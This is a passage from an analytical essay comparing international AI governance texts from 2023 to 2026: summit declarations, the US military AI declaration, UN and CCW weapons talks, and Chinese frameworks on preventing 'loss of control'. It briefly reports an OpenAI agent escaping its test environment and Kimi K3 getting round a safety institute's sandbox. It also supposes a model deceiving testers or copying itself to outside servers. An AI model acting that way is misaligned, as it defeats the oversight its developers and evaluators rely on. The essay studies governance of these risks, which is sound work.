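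The words "control", "oversight", "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the declaration. In the nearest passage, headed "Secure and Trusted AI", the participants wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks. Elsewhere they wrote about affordable computing resources, scientific research, training for workers and energy efficiency. Under six of the seven headings, they "take note" of something voluntary, such as a charter on wider access to AI or a playbook on workforce development, and taking note does not require a government to do anything further.

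Companies also made new voluntary promises at the New Delhi summit, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), these covered matters such as sharing data on how people use AI and how it affects jobs, whereas the Seoul commitments dealt with when to stop building a model.

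The declaration contains nothing from weapons diplomacy, and nothing from AI safety research either.

### Why the language weakened

The language on control weakened, but not steadily. It was strongest in the Seoul ministers' statement, though the leaders' declaration issued the day before had none. The New Delhi declaration no longer included even the general acknowledgement of risk.

One reason is that the hosts chose different subjects. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, France held an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. India built its declaration around seven "chakras", or pillars, none of which concerned dangerous models. *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (Council of the EU, 2026), a revised draft that the EU circulated to its members on 10 February 2026, is almost identical to the final text, so the governments did not remove the control language in negotiations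 during the summit. They may have done so before 10 February, or India may never have proposed any.

American policy probably mattered as well. The United States rejected the Paris statement after warning against regulation, then accepted a text in New Delhi that favours voluntary, industry-led measures. Drafters who wanted an American signature had good reason to write it that way. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the Paris statement already omitted the language on control and the United States still refused to sign.

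Agreement also becomes harder as more countries take part, and many of the newcomers cared more about getting access to AI than about restraining it. The larger number of countries does not alone explain the change, however, since the 28 countries at Bletchley already included Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia, China and the United States, and they agreed on a sentence about control.

In July 2025, between the Paris and New Delhi summits, scientists meeting in Shanghai warned that some AI systems could already undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

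### A loss or a correction?

For people who wanted the summits to govern frontier AI, the change was a loss. At Bletchley, the United States and China had both acknowledged problems of control. In New Delhi they again signed a common text, this time with Russia, and could have used it to repeat the point or add to it. Fortune reported that the week was "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment, and that some people who had hoped for a real shift in AI governance left with mixed feelings.

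Others saw the change as overdue. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) described New Delhi as a decisive move from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits worldwide. There is a reasonable case for this, since only a few countries build frontier models. A country that lacks computing power and trained staff gains little from a summit about the dangers of models it cannot make, and may fear that safety rules will keep it from ever making them. More than three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration as endorsed Bletchley's.

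This case justifies adding paragraphs on access, but not removing the ones on control. The earlier texts covered both. At Bletchley the countries welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity, and in Seoul the ministers gave innovation and inclusivity a section each. The hazards have also become less theoretical since then. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its closed test environment.

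The practical loss was still fairly small, because no summit had required anyone to keep AI under control. The thresholds were the most valuable thing lost. Companies now have only the thresholds they set for themselves. If governments had agreed on common ones, outsiders could have used them to judge when a company should stop.

### The military declaration of 2023

The American-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* asked that people be able to switch an AI system off, which none of the four summits did. It gained its first endorsements in the same week as the Bletchley summit, and on 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed it. By March 2024, 54 states had done so, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). China signed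 the Bletchley declaration but did not endorse the military one. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggested that China and Russia may have objected more to the declaration's American authors than to its substance.

The declaration is not legally binding. Under the last of its ten measures, states should have safeguards against failures in military AI. They should be able to notice and prevent unintended effects, and to respond if a system in use shows "unintended behavior", for instance by disengaging it or switching it off.

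In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain the scope of this measure. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration. The declaration covers all military AI, including payroll and recruitment software, and the safeguards may be automatic. Their example is a space rocket with AI that monitors the flight and triggers self-destruction, because it reacts much faster than a person could. The measure therefore concerns control over a system, but a human need not exercise that control at the critical moment.

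The declaration is less demanding about decisions. It calls for senior officials to oversee the development and deployment of the most consequential systems. It also says that people who use a system or approve its use should have enough training to understand its limits and resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. This comes close to Article 36's demand that operators be properly informed, but the declaration does not require anyone to approve individual attacks, so it would allow an air defence system in automatic mode.

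The first version of the declaration on military use of AI and autonomy, which the United States released in February 2023, called on states to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons (Inside Unmanned Systems, *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*). This clause was the clearest statement of control over a decision, but it was removed for a reason unrelated to AI. Many signatories did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them, as Depp (2024) explains in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*.

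The clause on deactivation is older than the declaration. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, proposed that military AI should be "governable". A draft called for systems able to "disengage or deactivate" other systems that behaved in unintended ways. Some members thought this left too much to chance, so the board changed the wording to "human or automated disengagement or deactivation", according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*. Board members compared this requirement to an off switch in Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks 'off switch' to keep rogue AI in check*. The Pentagon adopted its own version of the principles in 2020, and NATO later adopted similar ones. The United States then offered them to other countries through the declaration, as *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible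 Military Use* (2023) describes.

The Defense Innovation Board knew both the weapons debate and AI safety research. Its *DIB AI Principles supporting document* cites papers on meaningful human control written for CCW delegates when discussing human responsibility, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by AI researchers, when discussing systems that keep learning after release. It also points to the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges when prices hit a set limit. The idea of an off switch could have come from any of these sources, or from ordinary engineering.

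Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons did not see the declaration as progress. The United States preferred voluntary good practice to binding rules, and an official of Stop Killer Robots called the US text "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

The Bletchley phrase "unintended issues of control" and the military phrase "unintended behavior" both refer to a difference between what a system does and what people meant it to do. One phrase probably did not come from the other, because the Bletchley declaration leaves out the ability to deactivate a system, which would have been the obvious thing to borrow from the military text.

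There is better evidence of words moving in the opposite direction. The United States had first presented its declaration at REAIM, a 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague. *Pathways to Action* (2026), from the same series of summits, warns of advances that "may outpace assurance methods", meaning the ways of checking that a system is reliable. Its examples are artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, terms that come from the debate on frontier AI. The next paragraph returns to the older concern of military diplomats, asking that AI systems that advise commanders "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement".

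## United Nations texts on weapons and on civilian AI

The United Nations has no single process for AI. States discuss autonomous weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. They discuss civilian AI in other Assembly resolutions, at UNESCO and, since July 2026, in a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Diplomats who work on weapons ask for human control or judgement over the use of force, and those who work on civilian AI ask for human oversight. Only a few UN texts deal with both.

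### What the General Assembly asked for

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. It asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on the weapons and on "the role of humans in the use of force". The resolution left open what that role should be, but Russia still voted against it.

A year later, in resolution 79/62, the Assembly called informal consultations in New York, which countries outside the CCW could also attend. It left the drafting of rules to the CCW's expert group. According to the Dutch government's briefing for the consultations, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, states had urged that group to finish as soon as possible, preferably before the end of 2025.

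The Assembly's first general resolution on AI, 78/265, followed on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting, and the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. It covers only AI "in the non-military domain". For systems that make or support decisions about people, states encouraged "human oversight", such as review of automated decisions. If a bank's software refuses a loan, for example, an employee might review the application.

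This is a form of control over a decision, but it can come after the decision, too late to help someone a weapon has already hit. The states did not ask that people be able to shut an AI system down.

In December 2024 the Assembly also began work, through resolution 79/239, on military AI other than autonomous weapons, such as software for intelligence or logistics, and again asked states for their views.

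### Two texts that join the subjects

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, from November 2021, is older and broader than all these resolutions. It is not binding, but all 193 member states adopted it, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The states asked for human oversight by individuals and, where appropriate, by the public. They accepted that people may hand over control in limited contexts, provided that people make that decision and remain responsible. They added that, "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems."

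That sentence would apply equally to a drone choosing a target and to hospital software choosing which patient gets the last ventilator. In it, the states demand control over a decision, although the text is mainly about civilian AI. "As a rule" allows exceptions, but the states did not list any. An air defence crew could claim an exception for switching to automatic mode, because nobody can approve each shot in time.

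The other text is a speech to the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, in July 2023, where China's ambassador also spoke about both runaway AI and autonomous killing. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, named the CCW's guiding principles and UNESCO's Recommendation as two starting points for governing AI. He made three requests that involve human control or oversight:

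- On autonomous weapons, he wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. It would prohibit weapons that work "without human control or oversight" and that no army could use lawfully under humanitarian law.
- On nuclear weapons, he wanted states to agree that "human agency and control" are essential and that nobody should ever withdraw them.
- On AI systems in general, he asked the Council to lead the way towards common measures for "transparency, accountability, and oversight".

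Guterres covered both subjects in one speech but mostly used "control" for weapons and "oversight" for AI in general. He warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks" but did not ask that AI systems themselves stay under human control. The speech is therefore weak evidence that the wider demand for human control of AI came from the weapons debate, even though he knew both subjects well.

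Read literally, the ban Guterres proposed would cover only weapons that both lack human control and cannot be used lawfully. It might not cover a weapon that nobody controls but that reliably hits only tanks in an empty desert. China's definition also requires a weapon to meet every condition, but it sets five conditions rather than two.

Security Council Report expected members to disagree about whether the Council should deal with AI at all. The Council returned to the subject in December 2024 and September 2025, and both times Guterres insisted that decisions about the use of force must stay with humans.

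### The Compact, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

At the Summit of the Future in September 2024, world leaders dealt with autonomous weapons in the peace and security chapter of the Pact for the Future and with civilian AI in a separate annex, the Global Digital Compact. In the Compact, they promised to promote "robust human oversight" of AI systems and agreed to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025 through resolution 79/325 and restricted them to the non-military domain.

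Guterres had welcomed calls for a UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization or the UN's climate panel. States chose to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is similar to the climate panel. It has 40 members and no power to carry out inspections or set standards. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of IDAIS, and the journalist Maria Ressa.

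*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the panel's first report. The members found that the length of software task an AI agent can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. They also warned that by the time the evidence on a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The co-chairs declined to recommend any policy because they thought this would politicise the panel's work, so governments had no proposal to accept or reject.

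Participants discussed the report at the first session of the Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part on equal terms, alongside companies, researchers and campaigners. One of the four themes included "robust human oversight of AI systems", a phrase from the Compact.

In the six months before the session, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

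The ranking shows only what governments wanted most, so they may still have thought safety important. The panel estimated that the United States and China hold about 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Most of the other 191 governments have no frontier developer to oversee. A ministry without engineers could not check a foreign model even if it had the right to, so capacity-building may be such a government's first step towards oversight. But the government could also use that help to adopt AI more widely, with no one supervising the results.

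Guterres opened the Geneva session by calling for a global system of AI governance. He also repeated his appeal for controls on autonomous weapons, although weapons were outside the session's remit. White House adviser Katie Strickland, representing the United States, spoke about AI adoption and economic growth, while the European Union wanted an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

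Some participants in a later discussion of the Dialogue thought it had given developing countries their first real chance to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and the Assembly has not yet provided for any session after that.

### The weapons text of September 2026

In the weapons talks, negotiators had produced much more detailed wording on control. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of 18 December 2025, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" so that the use and effects of a weapon comply with international law. The experts suggested several ways to achieve this:

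- A person assesses the legal obligations, particularly those that concern how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.
- Commanders limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that the weapon can carry out by itself.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning during use.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself.

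The first two items concern the decision to use force, and the last two concern control over a system, so the draft was more specific about stopping a machine than the March 2024 resolution on civilian AI. The ban on changes a system makes to itself also addresses what China calls "evolution". But because the last item allows self-destruction instead of deactivation, a weapon could meet that requirement even if its crew could not call it back.

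The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) welcomed a later version that August, writing in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the draft captured much of what the group had discussed. In the final week, a few governments demanded changes. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told states that the report still required control and human judgement and specified how people should exercise them.

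Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the group, largely at the insistence of Russia and the United States, cut from its final report all mention of the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, and whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that the two governments also forced out a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. This was the most serious loss for control over decisions, because reviewing a target is how a person would find out that the machine had chosen wrongly.

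Governments also read the remaining words narrowly. According to a United Nations transcript of the meeting, Türkiye said before the adoption that "control and human judgment" sets no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant, direct control. It added that a weapon could still act autonomously within parameters a human had authorised. The British government took much the same view in 2013.

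### The decision of 21 November 2026

The CCW's review conference in November had to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a set of rules. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the treaty's 128 parties, and by November about 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Reuters's *Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and under the CCW's consensus rule the majority could not outvote these three countries.

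*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They set a deadline of 2028. The instrument could be a binding protocol or a political declaration. States left that choice open, as they had in 2023, when they gave the expert group a mandate to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025).

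Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded one could see the glass as half empty. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Nakamitsu's point is reasonable, since the experts' previous task was to list elements and the new one is to produce an instrument. But the decision adds no new restrictions on building autonomous weapons. Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by 2026, and Russia or the United States can still block a binding text in 2028.

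### What the separation does

Agreement on civilian AI is easier when weapons are handled separately. The United States and China could both accept the March 2024 resolution because it did not apply to their armed forces. Including weapons would have brought in the dispute that held up the CCW for years. The separation also lets specialists work on weapons. Britain praised the CCW in September for its grounding in humanitarian law and wanted the next stage to draw on legal, military and technical expertise.

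States agreed easily on civilian AI partly because of scope, but also because the resolution was not binding and called for little. A binding duty to keep civilian AI under human control, with inspections, would probably have divided them too.

Treating weapons and civilian AI separately creates a problem for general-purpose models, which one company may sell to a hospital, a bank and an army. A civil servant might use such a model to draft letters, while an air force uses it to find vehicles in drone footage and passes the results to an armed drone. The March 2024 resolution covers the drafting of letters, but whether the CCW's text covers the analysis of the footage depends on what counts as part of a weapon.

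In 2026, the expert group changed which components its characterization of lethal autonomous weapon systems covers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by Aurel Sari, compares the drafts. Earlier versions covered only "functionally integrated" components. They would exclude, in Sari's example, a military weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery that can fire without it. The final version covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target.

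In a network of sensors, software and launchers, the parts that work together may change from one attack to the next. Sari argues that something that is not itself a weapon might therefore count as part of one merely because it could contribute to an attack. States might then have to give it the legal review required for new weapons. The group's chair insisted that the new wording means the same as the old. The image-sorting model could fall under the CCW's text on Sari's reading, but on the chair's it probably would not unless the air force had built it into the drone's targeting system.

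Even on Sari's reading, the text would cover the model only as part of a weapon. If the model instead deceived its developer's testers, or copied itself to outside servers before it was sold, the fault would concern both the hospital and the air force. The CCW would have no reason to discuss it, and the Global Dialogue could discuss it only as a civilian matter. The process on military AI under resolution 79/239 could take up the air force's use of the model, but not the hospital's. All three could give sensible advice, but none would be responsible for control over the model itself.

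This gap is limited. Humanitarian law applies to an attack whatever technology is used, so armed forces must still distinguish soldiers from civilians. States can also regulate developers at home. But there is no international forum for the case in which nobody can correct or stop a model that both armies and civilians use.

Companies could partly fill the gap through their conditions of sale, for instance by barring customers from using a model to select targets. The American government has made that harder. Tanner and colleagues note that President Trump, in a June 2026 memorandum, ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

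Campaigners tried to link weapons and civilian AI during the last week of the expert talks. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event on 1 September at which speakers compared the EU's and South Korea's civilian AI laws with the CCW's wording on human judgement and control. The event, whose title included the phrase "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'", had no formal standing. The following week, Russia told the other CCW parties that discussing autonomous weapons in other forums would be counterproductive.

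## Xi Jinping's 2026 speech and China's rules against loss of control

In its 2023 Initiative, China asked developers to keep AI under human control but did not explain how. Chinese regulators have since suggested some ways to do this, almost all of them in non-binding guidance. In July 2026 Xi Jinping repeated the request in Shanghai and spoke of preventing "loss of control" (失控). Analysts disagree about what he meant by control.

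### The first framework, 2024

TC260, which drafts many of China's technical standards for AI, is a committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. In September 2024 it published *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (TC260, 2024) to put the Initiative into practice. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), this was the first Chinese framework to explicitly describe a future loss of control.

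TC260 placed loss of control last in its list of ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. The committee thought a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. Self-copying and power seeking were also among the red lines scientists had proposed in Beijing six months earlier, but TC260 only listed them as risks.

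TC260 matched each group of risks with technical countermeasures, but the two for ethical risks barely address loss of control. The first is that developers should filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, and the second is that AI systems in key sectors should have emergency controls. The general guidelines for developers are more useful. They advise developers to devise reliable alignment methods, test their models regularly, including in sandboxes, and be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version. TC260 did not ask developers to test whether a model can copy itself.

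The committee said that users in key sectors, such as government departments and organisations responsible for public safety and health, should ensure that AI products "operate under human authorization and remain subject to human control". These users should also record when staff reject an AI's decision, and be able to switch quickly to manual methods after an accident.

This fills a gap in the Initiative, which addressed only developers. But users can switch off only their own copy of a model. A model that escapes from its developer's computers during training has no users yet, and the 2024 guidelines give the developer no comparable duty to keep it under human control.

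### An international plan and a second framework, 2025

In July 2025, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf, 2025), a thirteen-point plan for other governments, companies and organisations. It calls for AI to be controllable, for a system of risk tests, and for countries to share information about threats. It does not mention human control or loss of control and sets no separate duties for developers, so China asked for less on this subject than it had in 2023.

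Chinese experts were raising the subject at the time. AI Safety in China's *World AI Conference Recap* reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned at the conference that AI which repeatedly improves itself could escape control.

Seven weeks later, on 15 September, TC260 released the second version of its framework, which added preventing loss of control to its governing principles. The committee now thought that AI might make a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence and then begin to gather resources and copy itself. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) quotes the new principle, which repeats the Initiative's sixteen-character clause on human control word for word. The clause directly follows a phrase about strictly preventing loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development.

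Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in a commentary on the regulator's website. According to China Daily, he thought the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

The second framework sets a higher standard for developers, who should regularly test whether a model might pose a risk of loss of control. The English version in the Tsinghua glossary says developers "will be required" to do this, but the Chinese sentence has no word for "required".

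*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes two further measures: people should keep "final decision-making authority" at critical stages, and systems should have circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Like China's 2021 ethics code, these measures combine control over decisions with control over systems.

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and people who download them could run the models without a circuit breaker. TC260 acknowledged that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It asked only for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another, a remedy Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

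### How much of this is binding

Neither the 2025 framework nor the Action Plan is legally binding, and TC260 also presented the 2024 framework as guidelines. The committee released a third version of the framework in September 2026, according to AI Safety in China (2026), a newsletter from Concordia AI.

Such guidance can still become binding. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary one from the American standards institute NIST, but expect China to turn its guidance into standards and rules much faster. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, soon took effect. Ten days after the second framework, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. The second framework has five grades, from low to "extremely serious", according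 to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The labelling standards do not concern loss of control, but a grading standard could if regulators attached duties to the highest grades.

According to *AI Safety in China*, the 2025 revision of China's Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements. A standards body's guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly.

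The most specific demands on developers concern AI agents. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other authorities issued joint guidelines that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to The Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. These requirements come closer to a working definition of control over a system than anything in the Initiative, because they cover both noticing a fault and acting on it. But "improve" sets no minimum, so a developer could comply and still be unable to stop its agent.

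A senior foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very capable AI could escape control but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term.

### The speech of 17 July 2026

Xi opened the 2026 World AI Conference in person for the first time. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he made four recommendations to all countries, on innovation, security, culture and global governance.

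On security, Xi called AI a "trusted tool for humanity" and asked countries to take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. He said they should set up laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control". The Chinese text of the speech repeats the clause from the ethics code and the Initiative character for character.

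Xi added a list of means and placed the duty on countries, whereas in 2023 it fell on developers. The Chinese sentence in the speech has no subject, but the official translators supplied "we", which in context means countries. Norbert Wiener feared that people would lack the information they needed when they had to turn a machine off. Monitoring and early warning would give governments that information. Emergency response would give them a way to act on it, although Xi did not specify what they should do to a model that had escaped.

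Xi returned to the subject near the end of the speech, arguing that the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures to "forestall loss of control". In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments from DigiChina, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS considers this his first known mention of the risk in AI specifically. He had given a similar warning at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general.

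Chinese officials and companies look to such speeches for direction, although they are not law. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what AI companies may publish. She also noted that Xi was not ready to give up open-source AI. He encouraged it in his first recommendation and asked for permanent human control in his second, but did not explain how to reconcile the two.

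### The chair's statement and the new organisation

*Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (World AI Conference, 2026) has fifteen points. The seventh repeats Xi's four means and the demand that AI "always remains under human control". The statement does not contain the phrase "loss of control".

The chair, however, was more specific than Xi about companies. The chair said that leading AI companies should conduct research "with prudence", give large language models the necessary guardrails and release frontier models safely. The chair's reason was the danger that such models pose to power grids, banks, telecommunications and transport, which suggests more concern about cyberattacks than about loss of control. The chair also said that AI agents should have clear limits on what they may decide and do, and that their behaviour should be traceable. None of this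 is binding, and a chair's statement does not commit the countries that attended.

Governments also signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters in the city. According to the chair's statement, WAICO's purpose is to help developing countries build, use and govern AI. The statement's list of principles for the organisation includes sovereignty, equality between states and respect for different civilisations, but not human control or safety. China did not present WAICO as a body for preventing loss of control, though the organisation may still take up human control as part of "governance".

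### What does Beijing mean by control?

"Controllability" in Chinese policy is as ambiguous as the older phrase "secure and controllable", as Arcesati points out.

The meaning of "loss of control" is no more settled. Li Qiang, a professor of military law who wrote the Tsinghua glossary, found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI. TC260 used it both for AI escaping its operators and for terrorists obtaining knowledge about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which is a form of misuse.

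Li proposed his own definition of loss of control, in which a system fails to pursue the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. He also suggested borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" means that the state supports the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular acts. These tests roughly match control over a system and control over a decision. But neither test, as Li states it, covers whether the state could make the group stop, which is the main concern with AI.

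#### Concern about how models behave

MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, treats Xi's speech as sincere. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) describes the speech as a warning that AI could escape human control, and lists it with earlier Chinese statements as evidence that Beijing is willing to cooperate.

Arcesati does not think the speech shows that China's leaders worry about alignment the way AI safety researchers do, but she sees a possible sign of such concern in its distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Inherent risks come from the technology itself, so Xi may have been thinking of models that behave unpredictably because of flaws in their design. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group also found it notable that he mentioned these risks so prominently, because Chinese leaders used to leave safety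 to the end of a speech or mention it only in passing.

The clue is weaker if Xi was using the regulators' categories. In the 2024 framework, inherent risks include unexplainable results and false output, but also foreign export restrictions that cut off the supply of chips. TC260 put AI that seizes control in the other category, risks from applications. The 2025 framework adds a third category, "derivative" risks, another translation of the word that Xi's translators rendered as "secondary". Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists self-aware AI beyond human control in this third category, along with job losses and data centres' electricity use. Loss of control is therefore a secondary risk in the 2025 framework, not an inherent one.

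The frameworks' content is better evidence. The committee writes about AI copying itself and asks developers to test for loss of control, so it is plainly concerned with how models behave. The 2025 framework also had contributors from China's leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. This shows that the people who advise the government have this concern. Xi's few sentences are consistent with it but too general to show how far he shares it.

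#### Preserving human judgement and power

The day before the speech, the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal published an essay on AI. Arcesati thinks that, if the essay is taken at face value, the party is leaning towards a wider idea of human control that includes keeping human judgement, subjectivity and power. She contrasts this with Western debates, which focus on superintelligence's threat to human existence.

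Parts of the other texts fit her interpretation. Xi asked how people should "get along with thinking machines" and wanted human wisdom to guide AI's development. In the 2025 framework, TC260 worried that people who rely on AI would lose the ability to learn, do research and create independently.

The contrast with the West is less sharp than Arcesati suggests, because OpenAI's leaders expressed a similar worry four months later. This interpretation also does not fully fit the speech itself, because the measures Xi proposed would help officials detect and contain an accident but would do little for a manager who has stopped thinking for himself because the software is usually right.

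#### Political control at home

Sheehan and Singer write that the party fears AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". The main motive for China's existing binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content, and Sheehan and Singer do not expect this to change. China has so far covered loss of control mostly in guidance, and this difference is good evidence of the government's priorities.

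Two months after the speech, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay in a magazine of the internet regulator. He named six main risks, including threats to the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Chen wrote that hostile forces use AI to spread political rumours cheaply, which directly threatens China's "political, institutional and ideological security" (China Daily, 2026, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*). He also warned about foreign spies, cyberattacks and Chinese users who give sensitive data to foreign AI products. In each case, the danger comes from people using AI rather than from AI disobeying them.

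Chen asked for a supervision platform, early warning and faster legislation, much as Xi had. A government could use these to catch a model that copies itself or one that criticises the party, so the list does not show which it has in mind. Chen's job is to protect the state from its enemies, so he would be expected to stress those dangers, and his essay is weak evidence that Xi meant the same by "loss of control". The description of AI that copies itself and gathers resources also has no obvious use in censorship.

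#### A bid for leadership

Most of the speech was about development. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries, and AI centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, presented the speech as diplomacy to challenge American dominance. Schaefer sees WAICO as a rival to Western-led bodies and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese AI, but she won't believe it is working until more countries join.

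Right after his sentence on human control, Xi said that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. He named nobody, but China regularly objects in these terms to American restrictions on technology, and Chen made a similar objection in his essay. MIRI quotes the sentence on human control but leaves out this complaint. A government can sincerely fear runaway AI and also resent export controls. But the complaint limits what Xi was offering, because he could reject a foreign restriction on chips on the same grounds even if its purpose was to slow down dangerous AI.

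Lu argues that Beijing treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, she says, China must show foreign governments and customers that it shares their concerns if it wants to lead.

This explains why Xi would raise the subject before an international audience in 2026, but not where the policy came from. In 2025 China left loss of control out of the Action Plan, which it wrote for the world, and included it in the framework, which Sheehan and Singer judge to be mainly for domestic use. If China had wanted the phrase chiefly to impress foreigners, it would have put it in the Action Plan instead. Human control is also not among the stated aims of WAICO, the main instrument of the leadership bid.

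New rules would be better evidence than another speech. Arcesati is watching whether Xi's speech leads to more technical safety research or to tighter control of the industry. The research matters more for preventing loss of control, since Chinese models have begun to show such behaviour. Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model to coincide with the Shanghai conference, and in August the model got round the sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it.

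## Human control at the US–China leaders' meetings, 2024 to 2026

In July 2026 Xi Jinping asked all countries to keep AI under human control. He made the request directly to President Donald Trump in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Trump did not accept it as a shared duty. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reported a different agreement, that humans must be involved in military decisions. The clearest written commitment by both governments is older and covers only nuclear weapons.

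### The nuclear statement of November 2024

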